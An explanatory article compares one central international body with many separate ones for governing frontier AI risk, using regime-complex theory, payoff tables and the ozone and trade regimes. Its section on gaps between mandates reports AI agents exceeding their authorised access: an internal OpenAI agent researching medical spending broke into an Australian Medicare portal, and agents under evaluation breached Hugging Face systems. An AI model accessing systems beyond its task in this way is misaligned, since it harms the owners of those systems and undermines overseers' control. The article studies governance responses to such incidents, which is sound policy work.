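# One central body or many: how international governance of frontier AI risk could be organized

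## What is meant by centralized and fragmented governance of frontier AI?

International governance of frontier AI consists of the agreements, organizations and shared practices that states use to try to manage the most severe risks from the most capable AI systems. The United Nations, the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy economies), the Council of Europe, a series of summits, national testing institutes and, since July 2026, a new organization in Shanghai each do part of this work, and no single institution is in charge. Scholars and governments disagree over whether one central body should take over most of it, or whether many bodies with overlapping tasks can do as well or better. They use terms that political scientists developed to study other subjects, such as trade, the ozone layer and the ownership of seeds.

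### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which only a small number of developers make. A general-purpose system can do a wide variety of tasks, such as writing software and answering biology questions, while a narrow system might only read mammograms. The term entered diplomacy in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* identified particular safety risks at the "frontier", meaning chiefly models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, and an institution with a mandate over frontier AI has to keep updating which models it oversees.

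Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, through either misuse or loss of control. Misuse includes using a capable AI system to launch a cyberattack on infrastructure or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. This definition of loss of control follows the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which discusses an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at the developer OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel is a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these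 systems will stay controllable.

In its preliminary report two months earlier, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, was more guarded in a statement printed in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. Neither statement includes a numerical estimate of the risk, but the debate over institutions can proceed without one as long as governments think the danger is serious enough to ask who should watch for it.

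Harm of this kind could spread from a local failure across organizational and national boundaries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. But the resources needed to build frontier systems are concentrated in very few places. The panel's preliminary report found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35 and everyone else produced 13. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. ASML in Europe dominates the market for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia dominates the manufacture of leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA in the United States dominates the design of AI chips. At each of these steps, one provider has at least 80% of the world market.

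Most governments therefore face risks from systems that they can neither build nor inspect. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone could cover about nine-tenths of the computing power in those clusters, and an agreement without either of them would cover about a tenth. But even these two governments do not make most of the decisions. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that these firms largely choose what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States still have considerable power, for instance through US export controls on advanced chips. Chesterman concludes that institutional design is inseparable from the distribution of power. This caution applies to everything that follows, because reorganizing institutions would not by itself change who controls the chips,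 the models or the firms.

### Regimes and regime complexes

The political scientist Stephen Krasner defined a regime in 1982 as the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which states' expectations converge on a given issue. A regime is broader than an organization. The trade regime, for example, includes the principle that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) treat all other members equally, and the procedures for settling disputes about it. The WTO, with its staff and its building in Geneva, is the organization that administers them. A regime can also exist with hardly any organization, if states expect one another to behave in a certain way.

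Many issues have more than one regime. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of partially overlapping regimes on one issue with no hierarchy among them. Their case was the ownership of plant genes. For most of history anyone could take a seed or a cutting and use it. Once biotechnology made the genes valuable, governments wrote rules about them in several places, and Raustiala and Victor count five separate regimes:

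- a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders
- the UN Food and Agriculture Organization
- an international network of crop research centers with its gene banks
- the WTO's agreement on intellectual property
- the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity

No rule ranks these five, so an agreement that states reach in one forum does not automatically extend to the others or override agreements made in them. Raustiala and Victor also expected such complexes to show path dependence, meaning that existing rules constrain what negotiators can write next. Governments that wanted a central AI body today would face this constraint, because they would have to fit it among the bodies they have already created.

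Scholars differ slightly over the definition. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, require three or more regimes with overlapping membership whose interactions may cause problems, and Chesterman notes a later debate over whether the lack of hierarchy is essential. AI governance clearly meets Raustiala and Victor's looser definition. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how much trouble the overlaps cause.

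### Centralization as a matter of degree

Centralization is the degree to which a single international institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Fragmentation is a patchwork of institutions that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Real cases lie on a spectrum between the two.

Trade governance is near the centralized end of the spectrum, and environmental governance is near the fragmented end. Cihon and colleagues report that the WTO's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) put the number of multilateral environmental agreements in force at more than 700, most of which had evolved independently. The UN has an environment program, but no treaty body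 has to defer to it when their mandates overlap.

In a fully centralized system, every relevant country would follow the same rules, take part in the same decisions and accept a common core of commitments. Biermann and colleagues found no clear case of this. Their nearest candidate was the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties in 2009 but still lacked the United States and Somalia.

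Whether governance counts as centralized or fragmented also depends on how broadly the issue is defined. Environmental protection as a whole is highly fragmented, but one small part of it, protection of the ozone layer, is among the most tightly organized areas in world politics. AI governance could likewise be fragmented overall but centralized for catastrophic risk. Labor markets, self-driving cars, surveillance and autonomous weapons all raise international questions, but a central body for catastrophic risk need not deal with most of them. Cihon and colleagues suggest that states could make such a body responsible for only some of the linked problems, such as potentially high-risk applications, or only for the underlying hardware.

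These terms are meant neutrally, although "fragmentation" sounds negative and "decentralization" positive. Biermann and colleagues avoid "decentralization" because it presupposes a center. Zelli and van Asselt (2013), in *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance*, count private norms as part of fragmented governance, alongside treaties and public organizations. Private norms are hard to leave out when describing AI governance. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, and these frameworks remain voluntary in most countries.

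### What a central body might be central in

A body can be central in one function of governance and have no role in the others. For frontier AI the functions are:

- assessing evidence, which means establishing what AI systems can do and how strong the case for each risk is;
- setting norms, or agreeing on what developers and states ought and ought not to do;
- writing standards, which turn a norm such as "test before release" into a procedure that an engineer can follow;
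- testing systems, the main work of AI safety institutes, as people still call these government bodies although Britain and the United States have renamed theirs;
- verifying, or checking whether the parties to an agreement keep their commitments;
- enforcing, or making them keep those commitments, for example by imposing a cost on a party that breaks them;
- responding to emergencies, from the first warning to other governments to the containment of a system that is already causing harm.

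Verification and enforcement are separate functions, though they are easy to confuse. Inspectors may discover a violation but lack the power to act on it, and a state that could punish violators may have no reliable way to identify them.

The functions also differ in how much they require of states. A government gives up much more by letting foreign inspectors into a data center than by nominating a scientist to a panel. The UN's scientific panel describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI, which makes it the central body within the UN for assessing evidence. But it has no say over enforcement, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

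Chesterman lists the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) among the bodies that writers most often propose as models for AI. The IPCC assesses evidence, while the IAEA sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Familiar slogans such as "an IPCC for AI" and "an IAEA for AI" can therefore mislead. Supporters of each favor a central institution, but for different work, and either could consistently want many separate bodies for everything else.

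### Three grades of fragmentation

The parts of a fragmented arrangement may work together or conflict. Biermann and colleagues distinguish three degrees of fragmentation (synergistic, cooperative and conflictive) and use the same criteria for each.

| Criterion | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration of institutions | One core institution, with close ties to the others | Core institutions, with loose ties to the others | Different institutions with little connection |
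| Compatibility of norms | Core norms form one system | Core norms do not conflict | Core norms conflict |
| Alignment of the main actors | All relevant actors support the same institutions | Some actors stay outside the main institutions but cooperate | Major actors support different institutions |

Ozone governance is their example of synergistic fragmentation. States agreed on a framework convention in Vienna in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, then amended the protocol four times between 1990 and 1999 to cover more substances. Each amendment must be ratified separately, and some states haven't ratified them all. The result resembles five concentric circles of states, the widest being the parties to the original protocol. The convention and the protocol link these groups, and no significant institution works on the problem outside them.

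Biermann and colleagues judged climate governance, as it stood in 2009, to be cooperative overall. Almost every state had ratified the 1992 climate convention, but the United States had stayed out of its Kyoto Protocol, and a growing number of partnerships, carbon markets and ministerial dialogues operated alongside the UN process with loose ties to it. There were also signs of conflict. The US-backed Asia-Pacific Partnership of 2005 departed from key features of the UN regime, including its different treatment of rich and poor countries. Its founders knew the UN regime well and built the partnership in response to it, so this fragmentation was deliberate and a better organizational structure would not have prevented it.

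Their example of conflictive fragmentation is again plant genes. The WTO's intellectual property agreement strengthens private rights over genetic inventions, while the biodiversity convention reaffirms states' sovereign rights over biological resources. Industrialized and developing countries fought hard over both texts, and the United States did not ratify the convention. Each side later concluded further agreements that favored its own approach.

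The boundaries between the grades are blurry, as Biermann and colleagues admit, and one issue can show features of all of them or move from one to another over time. The typology also doesn't measure whether an arrangement solves its problem, so an arrangement could count as synergistic and still demand very little of anyone. They treat that question separately, by asking how fast states reach agreement, how ambitious the rules are, who takes part and how fair the outcome is.

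### Conflict, coordination and gaps

In a field where new institutions appear every few months, a single classification dates quickly. Cihon and colleagues propose to monitor the AI regime complex over time with three questions:

- Do the bodies conflict? Their principles, rules or goals may contradict or undermine one another.
- Do they coordinate? Signs of it include liaison arrangements, joint initiatives and rules that reinforce one another.
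- Do they fill gaps? Here the test is whether the bodies, without anyone directing them, take up problems that no institution yet covers.

For evidence, they suggest surveying experts and practitioners, analyzing the networks that link the institutions, and using software to search official texts for contradictions. They also name two bodies that could regularly review the findings, the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and the board that coordinates the heads of UN agencies. The results could then inform whether to centralize further.

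The questions about conflict and coordination correspond roughly to what Biermann and colleagues mean by compatible norms and integrated institutions. The question about gaps has no counterpart in their typology, and it may be the most important one for catastrophic risk. A dozen bodies could agree on everything while none of them had the task of stopping a dangerous system. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues gave two examples of problems that international law does not clearly cover, AI-enabled cyberwarfare and high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). The typology also covers whether the major powers support the same institutions, which the monitoring questions can miss.

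### How the question arose

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States vetoed the plan in 2019 at the G7, a group of seven large industrialized democracies, and the negotiations moved to the OECD. According to Cihon and colleagues, some scholars had already proposed a central International Artificial Intelligence Organisation, while others preferred looser coordinating committees or existing international law.

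Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other regimes to compare the options and endorsed neither outright. They counted efficiency and political power in favor of a central body, and slowness and brittleness against it. They thought a well-designed body could be worth having but feared that a poor design, once locked in, would be worse than fragmentation. A later journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, repeats their advice to expect fragmentation to persist for now and to watch whether the institutions organize themselves.

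Politicians and the public began to pay attention after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. The UN Secretary-General created an advisory body on AI in 2023. The Bletchley summit that November led to safety institutes on several continents and to the mandate for the *International AI Safety Report*, and summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature, and UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which provided for a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body, writes that states at that point had neither the willingness nor the money for anything more ambitious.

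The pace picked up again in the summer of 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Nine days later, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The foreign minister signed for China. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

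The main bodies and processes at the end of 2026 are these:

| Body or process | What it is or does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN panel of 40 experts that assesses evidence | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN forum on AI governance; next meets in New York in May 2027 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
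| *International AI Safety Report* | Expert synthesis of evidence on risks at the frontier | Bengio and colleagues |
| AI summits | High-level international meetings on AI since 2023 | Bengio and colleagues |
| AI safety institutes | Government bodies that test and study advanced AI | Chesterman |
| OECD | Intergovernmental organization; maintains a database of AI incidents | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
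| G7 | Group of seven states with joint foundational documents on AI | Chesterman |
| UNESCO | UN agency; adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 | Chesterman |
| Council of Europe | Regional organization behind the 2024 framework convention on AI | Chesterman |
| European Union | Regional union with a binding AI Act, adopted in 2024 | Chesterman |
| International Organization for Standardization | Writes technical standards, including for AI | Cihon and colleagues |
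| World AI Cooperation Organization | Intergovernmental organization with headquarters in Shanghai; founding agreement signed in July 2026 | Xinhua |

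## What goes wrong when no single body is in charge?

Supporters of a central body argue that some dangers now fall outside every institution's mandate, and that institutions with separate goals can undo one another's work. They add that poor states and civil society groups can't afford to take part in many institutions, and that rules tend to weaken when governments compete for an industry or can choose where to negotiate. They also expect a single institution to have more political weight. Cihon and colleagues drew these arguments in 2020 from the history of trade and environmental treaties, so the events of 2025 and 2026 can help test them.

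### Dangers outside every mandate

The argument from gaps assumes that AI can cause cross-border harm that no existing institution is responsible for handling, and that separate institutions will not reliably extend their mandates in time. If both are true, a body with general responsibility for catastrophic risk would at least make it clear whose job it is to act.

An incident in Australia is a small example. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's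 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patient records. It was still the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction, according to White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*.

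OpenAI notified the Australian government of an intrusion into a government portal almost three months after it happened. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days until OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and another 30 until it notified the government on 10 September. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public, and staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public in New York on the same day that AI developers addressed the UN Security Council on the need for safeguards.

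It is unclear whether anyone had an international legal duty to tell Canberra sooner. For nuclear accidents, a 1986 convention explicitly obliges states to notify others when radiation may cross their borders. The nearest equivalent for AI may be the general principle that a state must warn others of a danger it knows about. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. A duty of this kind would have applied to the US government only if its officials knew of the intrusion, and it would not have bound OpenAI directly. The rules on deliberate attacks by states do not fit well either because, as the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out, nothing suggests that the US government or OpenAI ordered the agent to break in.

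National law might fill this gap faster than a treaty could. By November Australia had announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found both the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. OpenAI apologized (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026), and one of its executives told parliament that the company would support such a requirement (Xinhua, *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

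A national or international duty to notify would have had a limited effect in this case. It could have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI waited, but for the other 54 days the company did not know what its agent had done. Legal duties also don't guarantee speed. Australia already requires its agencies to report serious data breaches to a regulator, but Services Australia reported 117 of 165 breaches at least 50 days after learning of them, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. A central authority might not have recognized the problem either. PM&C found that the government's procedures worked for malicious hacking but were not designed for a novel incident like this one, and that officials were slow to consider its wider implications.

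The case for an international arrangement is stronger beyond Australia. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity found attempted intrusions at several other sites, including those of US government agencies, Stone reports. A developer would have to work out whom to tell in each country, and governments without a reporting law would depend on its goodwill to learn of such incidents. Australia can bargain for more than goodwill. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry proposed letting companies train new models in the country only if its security agencies get early access to them. A poorer country where no company wants to train models has nothing similar to offer. An international contact point with a common reporting deadline would help such countries, and it would need far less authority than a world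 regulator.

### Institutions that work against each other

Two institutions can each do their own job well and still undo each other's work. The standard example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of refrigerant gases, as a replacement. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol promoted emissions that climate negotiators were trying to cut. States adopted a remedy only in 2016, with the protocol's Kigali Amendment, which has a long implementation period.

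AI governance may be especially prone to conflicting rules because nearly every use of AI depends on computing power and data, so a rule about either affects many policy areas at once. Suppose one body required developers to publish their tests for dangerous capabilities so that outsiders could check them, while another required them to keep the same results secret so that attackers couldn't use them. A developer could not obey both, and if neither body outranked the other, it would probably follow the rule it preferred.

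The HFC case is weaker support for a central AI body than it first appears. The contradiction arose at the boundary between climate policy and the tightly organized ozone regime, and a central body for frontier AI would have its own boundaries with trade, arms control and cybersecurity. A body broad enough to avoid them all would have to cover a large part of international politics. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also fixed the problem themselves by amending their treaty, without needing an order from a higher authority. The example does show that this kind of repair can be slow. The amendment came 29 years after the protocol, and frontier AI systems change a great deal in one year.

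Merging institutions would also do little if governments mean different things by the same words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analyzes official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. It scores how much more often terms appear within 15 words of each other than chance would predict, with higher scores meaning a closer association. The term closest to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the US texts (0.383). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as part of the infrastructure of society. They argue that coordination fails because the three are not trying to govern the same thing,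 even where they agree about values.

This finding needs some caution because the texts include a European statute, a US executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, and different kinds of document would use different words even if the governments behind them agreed. President Biden issued the US order, and President Trump revoked it in 2025, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation. But if Guo and Zhang are even partly right, members of a central body could sign the same sentence about safety and then enforce three different rules. Supporters could answer that a permanent institution would give governments the best chance of agreeing on definitions. That seems fair, although defining terms requires only a forum and some technical staff.

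### The cost of attending everything

Every institution needs a secretariat, experts and meetings, and its members have to pay for travel, monitor its work and file reports. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have produced what lawyers call "treaty congestion", which burdens rich and poor countries alike. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues saw the same thing starting in AI governance. Meetings were held around the world at the same time, and each organization had to hire its own machine-learning experts, who were in high demand. A large foreign ministry can send staff to a dozen forums. A small one has to choose, and a civil society group may not be able to afford any, so they have no say over the rules made in the forums they miss.

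There is good evidence that many countries are left out of international AI governance. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred others were party to none. The estimate does not show that cost is the reason. Several AI initiatives come from selective groups such as the G7 and the OECD, and cost does not explain the absence of governments that were not invited. Cihon and colleagues give no figures for the cost of taking part in AI forums, so it is hard to know how much money a merger would save or how many countries it would bring in.

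Any savings also depend on the central body replacing others. If the G7, the OECD and the UN forums all carry on, a poor state has one more organization to join. Setting up the central body would also be expensive and use up scarce political attention, and it might move discussions away from bodies that already have experience. States could make participation easier without merging anything, for example by paying for poorer delegations' travel or agreeing that one report will satisfy several institutions. This is probably the weakest of the four arguments for a strong central authority, because a shared secretariat could provide most of the benefit.

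### The race to the bottom

Safety rules cost companies money and slow them down, so each government that wants to attract or keep AI developers has a reason to ask less of them than its neighbors do. This argument holds only if companies can move, or credibly threaten to, and if a lax government gains more from the industry than it loses from the added risk. The second condition is plausible for catastrophic risk because much of the harm would fall on other countries.

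The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can trap two jurisdictions, A and B, that each choose strict or lax rules. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A does better by being lax (4 instead of 3), because the industry moves to A. If B is lax, A still does better by being lax (1 instead of 0), because otherwise it loses the industry and still lives with the risk. B faces the same choice, so both end up lax with 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Talking doesn't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking a promise to be strict. On these payoffs, the case for an outside authority that can force both to comply looks strong.

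Now suppose a strict jurisdiction bars companies based in a lax one from its market. The gain from being lax while a neighbor is strict then falls from 4 to 2.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to be strict if B is strict (3 instead of 2), but still prefers to be lax if B is lax. The game has two stable outcomes, both sides strict or both lax, because neither side would switch on its own. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

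A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If p is the probability that B is strict, A's expected payoff is 3p from strict rules and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from lax ones. Strict rules are better if p is more than one half. In the original game, lax rules were better by exactly 1 for every value of p.

So the two jurisdictions now need only a reason to expect each other to be strict, rather than a world regulator to punish them. A focal point, which is an option people choose because they expect others to choose it, can supply that reason. A central body could provide one by announcing a standard, and Cihon and colleagues credit centralized regimes with this role. But a technical standard from a specialized organization or the law of one very large market might work just as well. One proposal for a central body, which would certify whole jurisdictions, relies on market-access penalties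 of this kind.

If a lax jurisdiction loses d when it is excluded from the market, being strict is worthwhile only when confidence p is greater than 1/d. A penalty of 3 lowers the required confidence to one third, while a penalty of 1 or less never makes strictness worthwhile. Small markets therefore can't impose a large enough penalty alone. Exclusion may also hurt the country that imposes it, which would lose access to some of the best AI systems. If that country loses 1, the required confidence under the first version of the penalty rises from one half to two thirds, and its threat to exclude anyone becomes less believable.

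A more basic problem with relying on market access is that denying it keeps out products, but some of the danger from frontier AI comes from systems that nobody has put on sale. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system that reached Australia over the open internet, so closing the Australian market to lax developers would not have blocked it. The threat of closure could work only indirectly, by making OpenAI worry about its other business in the country. The two jurisdictions in the tables are also equal, whereas in reality one country has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI clusters.

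### What states and companies did in 2025 and 2026

Governments have loosened some AI rules since 2025, but examples of frontier developers moving abroad to escape safety rules are much harder to find. Chesterman writes that companies tend to seek out more permissive jurisdictions, but gives no AI example.

The clearest retreat that CERRE describes, in a report supported by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was in Colorado. In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The law required developers of systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans to manage the risk of discrimination. After objections from industry and the federal government, the state delayed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced much of it. The new version drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts, and instead lets consumers request human review. This is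 evidence that pressure can weaken rules, though the law concerned discrimination and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

The threat of losing an industry may affect rules before any company has moved. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a demanding frontier AI bill, out of concern for innovation in an industry based largely in the state. In 2025 California enacted a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. CERRE finds similar caution among what it calls middle powers, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. They rely mostly on guidelines and existing laws, partly because heavier regulation would put their small domestic firms at a further disadvantage against large foreign competitors.

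Rules have also spread between large markets. New York's original frontier AI bill resembled the one that California's governor had vetoed, but the version New York enacted is closer to California's SB 53, apparently to reduce friction between the two states. California's law served as a focal point without any higher authority imposing it. The two states converged on a moderate standard, weaker than New York's first draft. California's definitions of the models it covers also resemble those in the EU's AI Act. This is weak evidence of European influence, and we can infer little from it about whether companies follow European rules elsewhere.

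Australia's response to the Medicare incident aims both to attract frontier AI companies and to control them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommended that the government keep encouraging these companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, so that it has more leverage over them. Hosting an industry is usually thought to make a government more lenient. Both effects are possible, and it is too early to know which will be stronger in Australia, where the planned legislation is due in 2027.

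A central authority can end competition between jurisdictions by holding all of them to a low standard. The race-to-the-bottom argument for centralizing assumes that the center will be stricter than its parts, which fits poorly with the US federal government's actions. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to stop states from regulating AI. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a federal bill, the president issued an executive order to challenge such laws systematically. CERRE describes preparations for another attempt to override them through Congress. An international body whose leading members see AI as a race could also impose a low standard on all its members.

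### Choosing a convenient forum

Forum shopping resembles the race to the bottom, except that governments or companies choose among institutions. Cihon and colleagues list several ways to do it: moving an issue to another organization, abandoning one, founding a new one, or working in several at once so that they compete. For example, developed countries resisted dealing with intellectual property in the UN's trade and development conference. They tried to push the issue to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and later moved it to the WTO over developing countries' protests. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind, so the practice tends to favor the already powerful.

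As of 2020, leading AI companies had sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but did not appear to give the same priority to UN meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum. This pattern of attendance does not prove that the companies wanted weaker rules. States have since gone further and created rival organizations.

A central body would make forum shopping harder for countries that depend on it. It might not restrain the United States or China, since either could stay out or set up an alternative. Weaker parties also sometimes benefit from changing venues. Campaigners against landmines got the Ottawa Treaty by leaving a slow forum, and opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. A rule that kept every AI issue in one institution would also prevent such moves.

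### Political weight

The remaining argument is that a large institution gets its way more often than a small one. The main example is the WTO, whose influence has led environmental negotiators to avoid even discussing trade measures. Cihon and colleagues call this a chilling effect and note that it did not exist before states founded the WTO. By contrast, the Internet Governance Forum can discuss problems that involve many institutions but has no mandate to negotiate agreements about them. Like the WTO, a strong AI body might influence officials elsewhere, making trade officials or standards writers hesitate before undercutting a safety rule. It could also study where the technology is heading and use what it learns to guide policy in other institutions, which matters more when the future is this uncertain.

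The WTO's influence also had a drawback, because it protected trade rules at the expense of environmental ones. Similarly, an AI body charged with both promoting the industry and containing its risks could discourage other institutions from adopting safety rules it considered bad for growth.

It is also doubtful how much of the WTO's influence came from its structure. The United States expressly supported the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and later the WTO, and Cihon and colleagues concede that these institutions may simply have formalized power that states already had. States with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. If the United States and China also opposed a central AI body, it could have the same structure as the WTO but very little of its influence.

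## What can many separate bodies do better than one?

If neither the United States nor China backs a strong central body, the world will be left with many separate ones, at least for now. Some scholars argue that this arrangement has advantages of its own, because separate authorities can act without waiting for a treaty and can learn from one another's attempts. Having several bodies may also protect against the failure of any one of them. The scholars' view draws on two theories from political science, both developed mostly outside AI. The theory of polycentric governance explains how independent authorities can cooperate without a common superior. The theory of experimentalist governance adds a procedure for comparing what they try, which needs a center to run it.

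### Polycentric governance

The first theory began with American cities. In the 1950s, critics saw chaos in metropolitan areas with many overlapping governments. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues replied in 1961 that formally independent centers of decision could still work as a system if they took account of one another through competition, contracts or a shared way to settle conflicts. Elinor Ostrom and other researchers later compared police departments serving similar neighborhoods. They never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in the same metropolitan area at direct services to citizens, as Ostrom (2010) recalls in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*.

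Ostrom then applied the idea to climate change. The conventional theory of collective action predicts that nobody will make sacrifices for the common good unless an outside authority forces them to. Ostrom doubted this because field studies and laboratory experiments had found many small and medium-sized groups that cooperated without such an authority, and because cutting emissions also has local benefits. A family that insulates its house, for example, saves money whatever the rest of the world does. By 2010, ten US states had started a joint carbon market, and the mayors of 1,026 US cities had pledged to cut emissions.

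Ostrom thought that people accept costs when they trust most others to do their part, and that this trust grows more easily in small and medium-sized units with good links between them. In her World Bank paper *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, she argued that global policies alone are unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms. Separate units also try different approaches, so each can see what worked elsewhere.

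Ostrom wrote that polycentric systems were no panacea. Polluting industries can move to places with weaker rules, some actors contribute nothing, and others exploit the rules. Under one UN scheme, for example, some makers of refrigerant gases could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product as from selling the gases. Ostrom still considered a climate treaty a "vital, but missing step", but she objected to waiting for it before doing anything else.

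Partial action can reduce catastrophic risk from AI, as it can reduce emissions, even if one developer remains careless. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1% and the tenth does nothing, the total falls to about 1.9%. But if the tenth takes over the dangerous projects that the others dropped, and its own risk rises to 5%, the total is about 5.9%, so this displacement cancels about half of the reduction.

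Ostrom's other arguments apply less well to frontier AI. A state that makes a developer more careful bears much of the political burden and shares the benefit with the whole world, although it gains directly from hearing about incidents early. The small number of frontier developers should make trust easier, but they are commercial rivals who keep much of their work secret, so they can't easily tell whether the others are keeping their promises.

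### Experimentalist governance

In Ostrom's successful cases, local knowledge often stays unspoken and the center almost disappears. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, want local actors to explain their choices and to justify the results by measures that everyone has agreed on. They also give a center the continuing job of pooling information and organizing peer review. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. An experimentalist arrangement has five steps, and they require all five:

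1. The parties discuss a problem that they understand in broadly the same way. Governments agreed that certain chemicals threatened the ozone layer, but not on how serious the threat was.
2. They adopt a framework with open-ended goals. The first target was to halve the use of the most common of these chemicals by 1998, although nobody knew whether industry could find all the substitutes.
3. They leave the methods to people who know the local conditions. Makers and users of solvents, refrigerants and fire extinguishers tried out alternatives in working groups.
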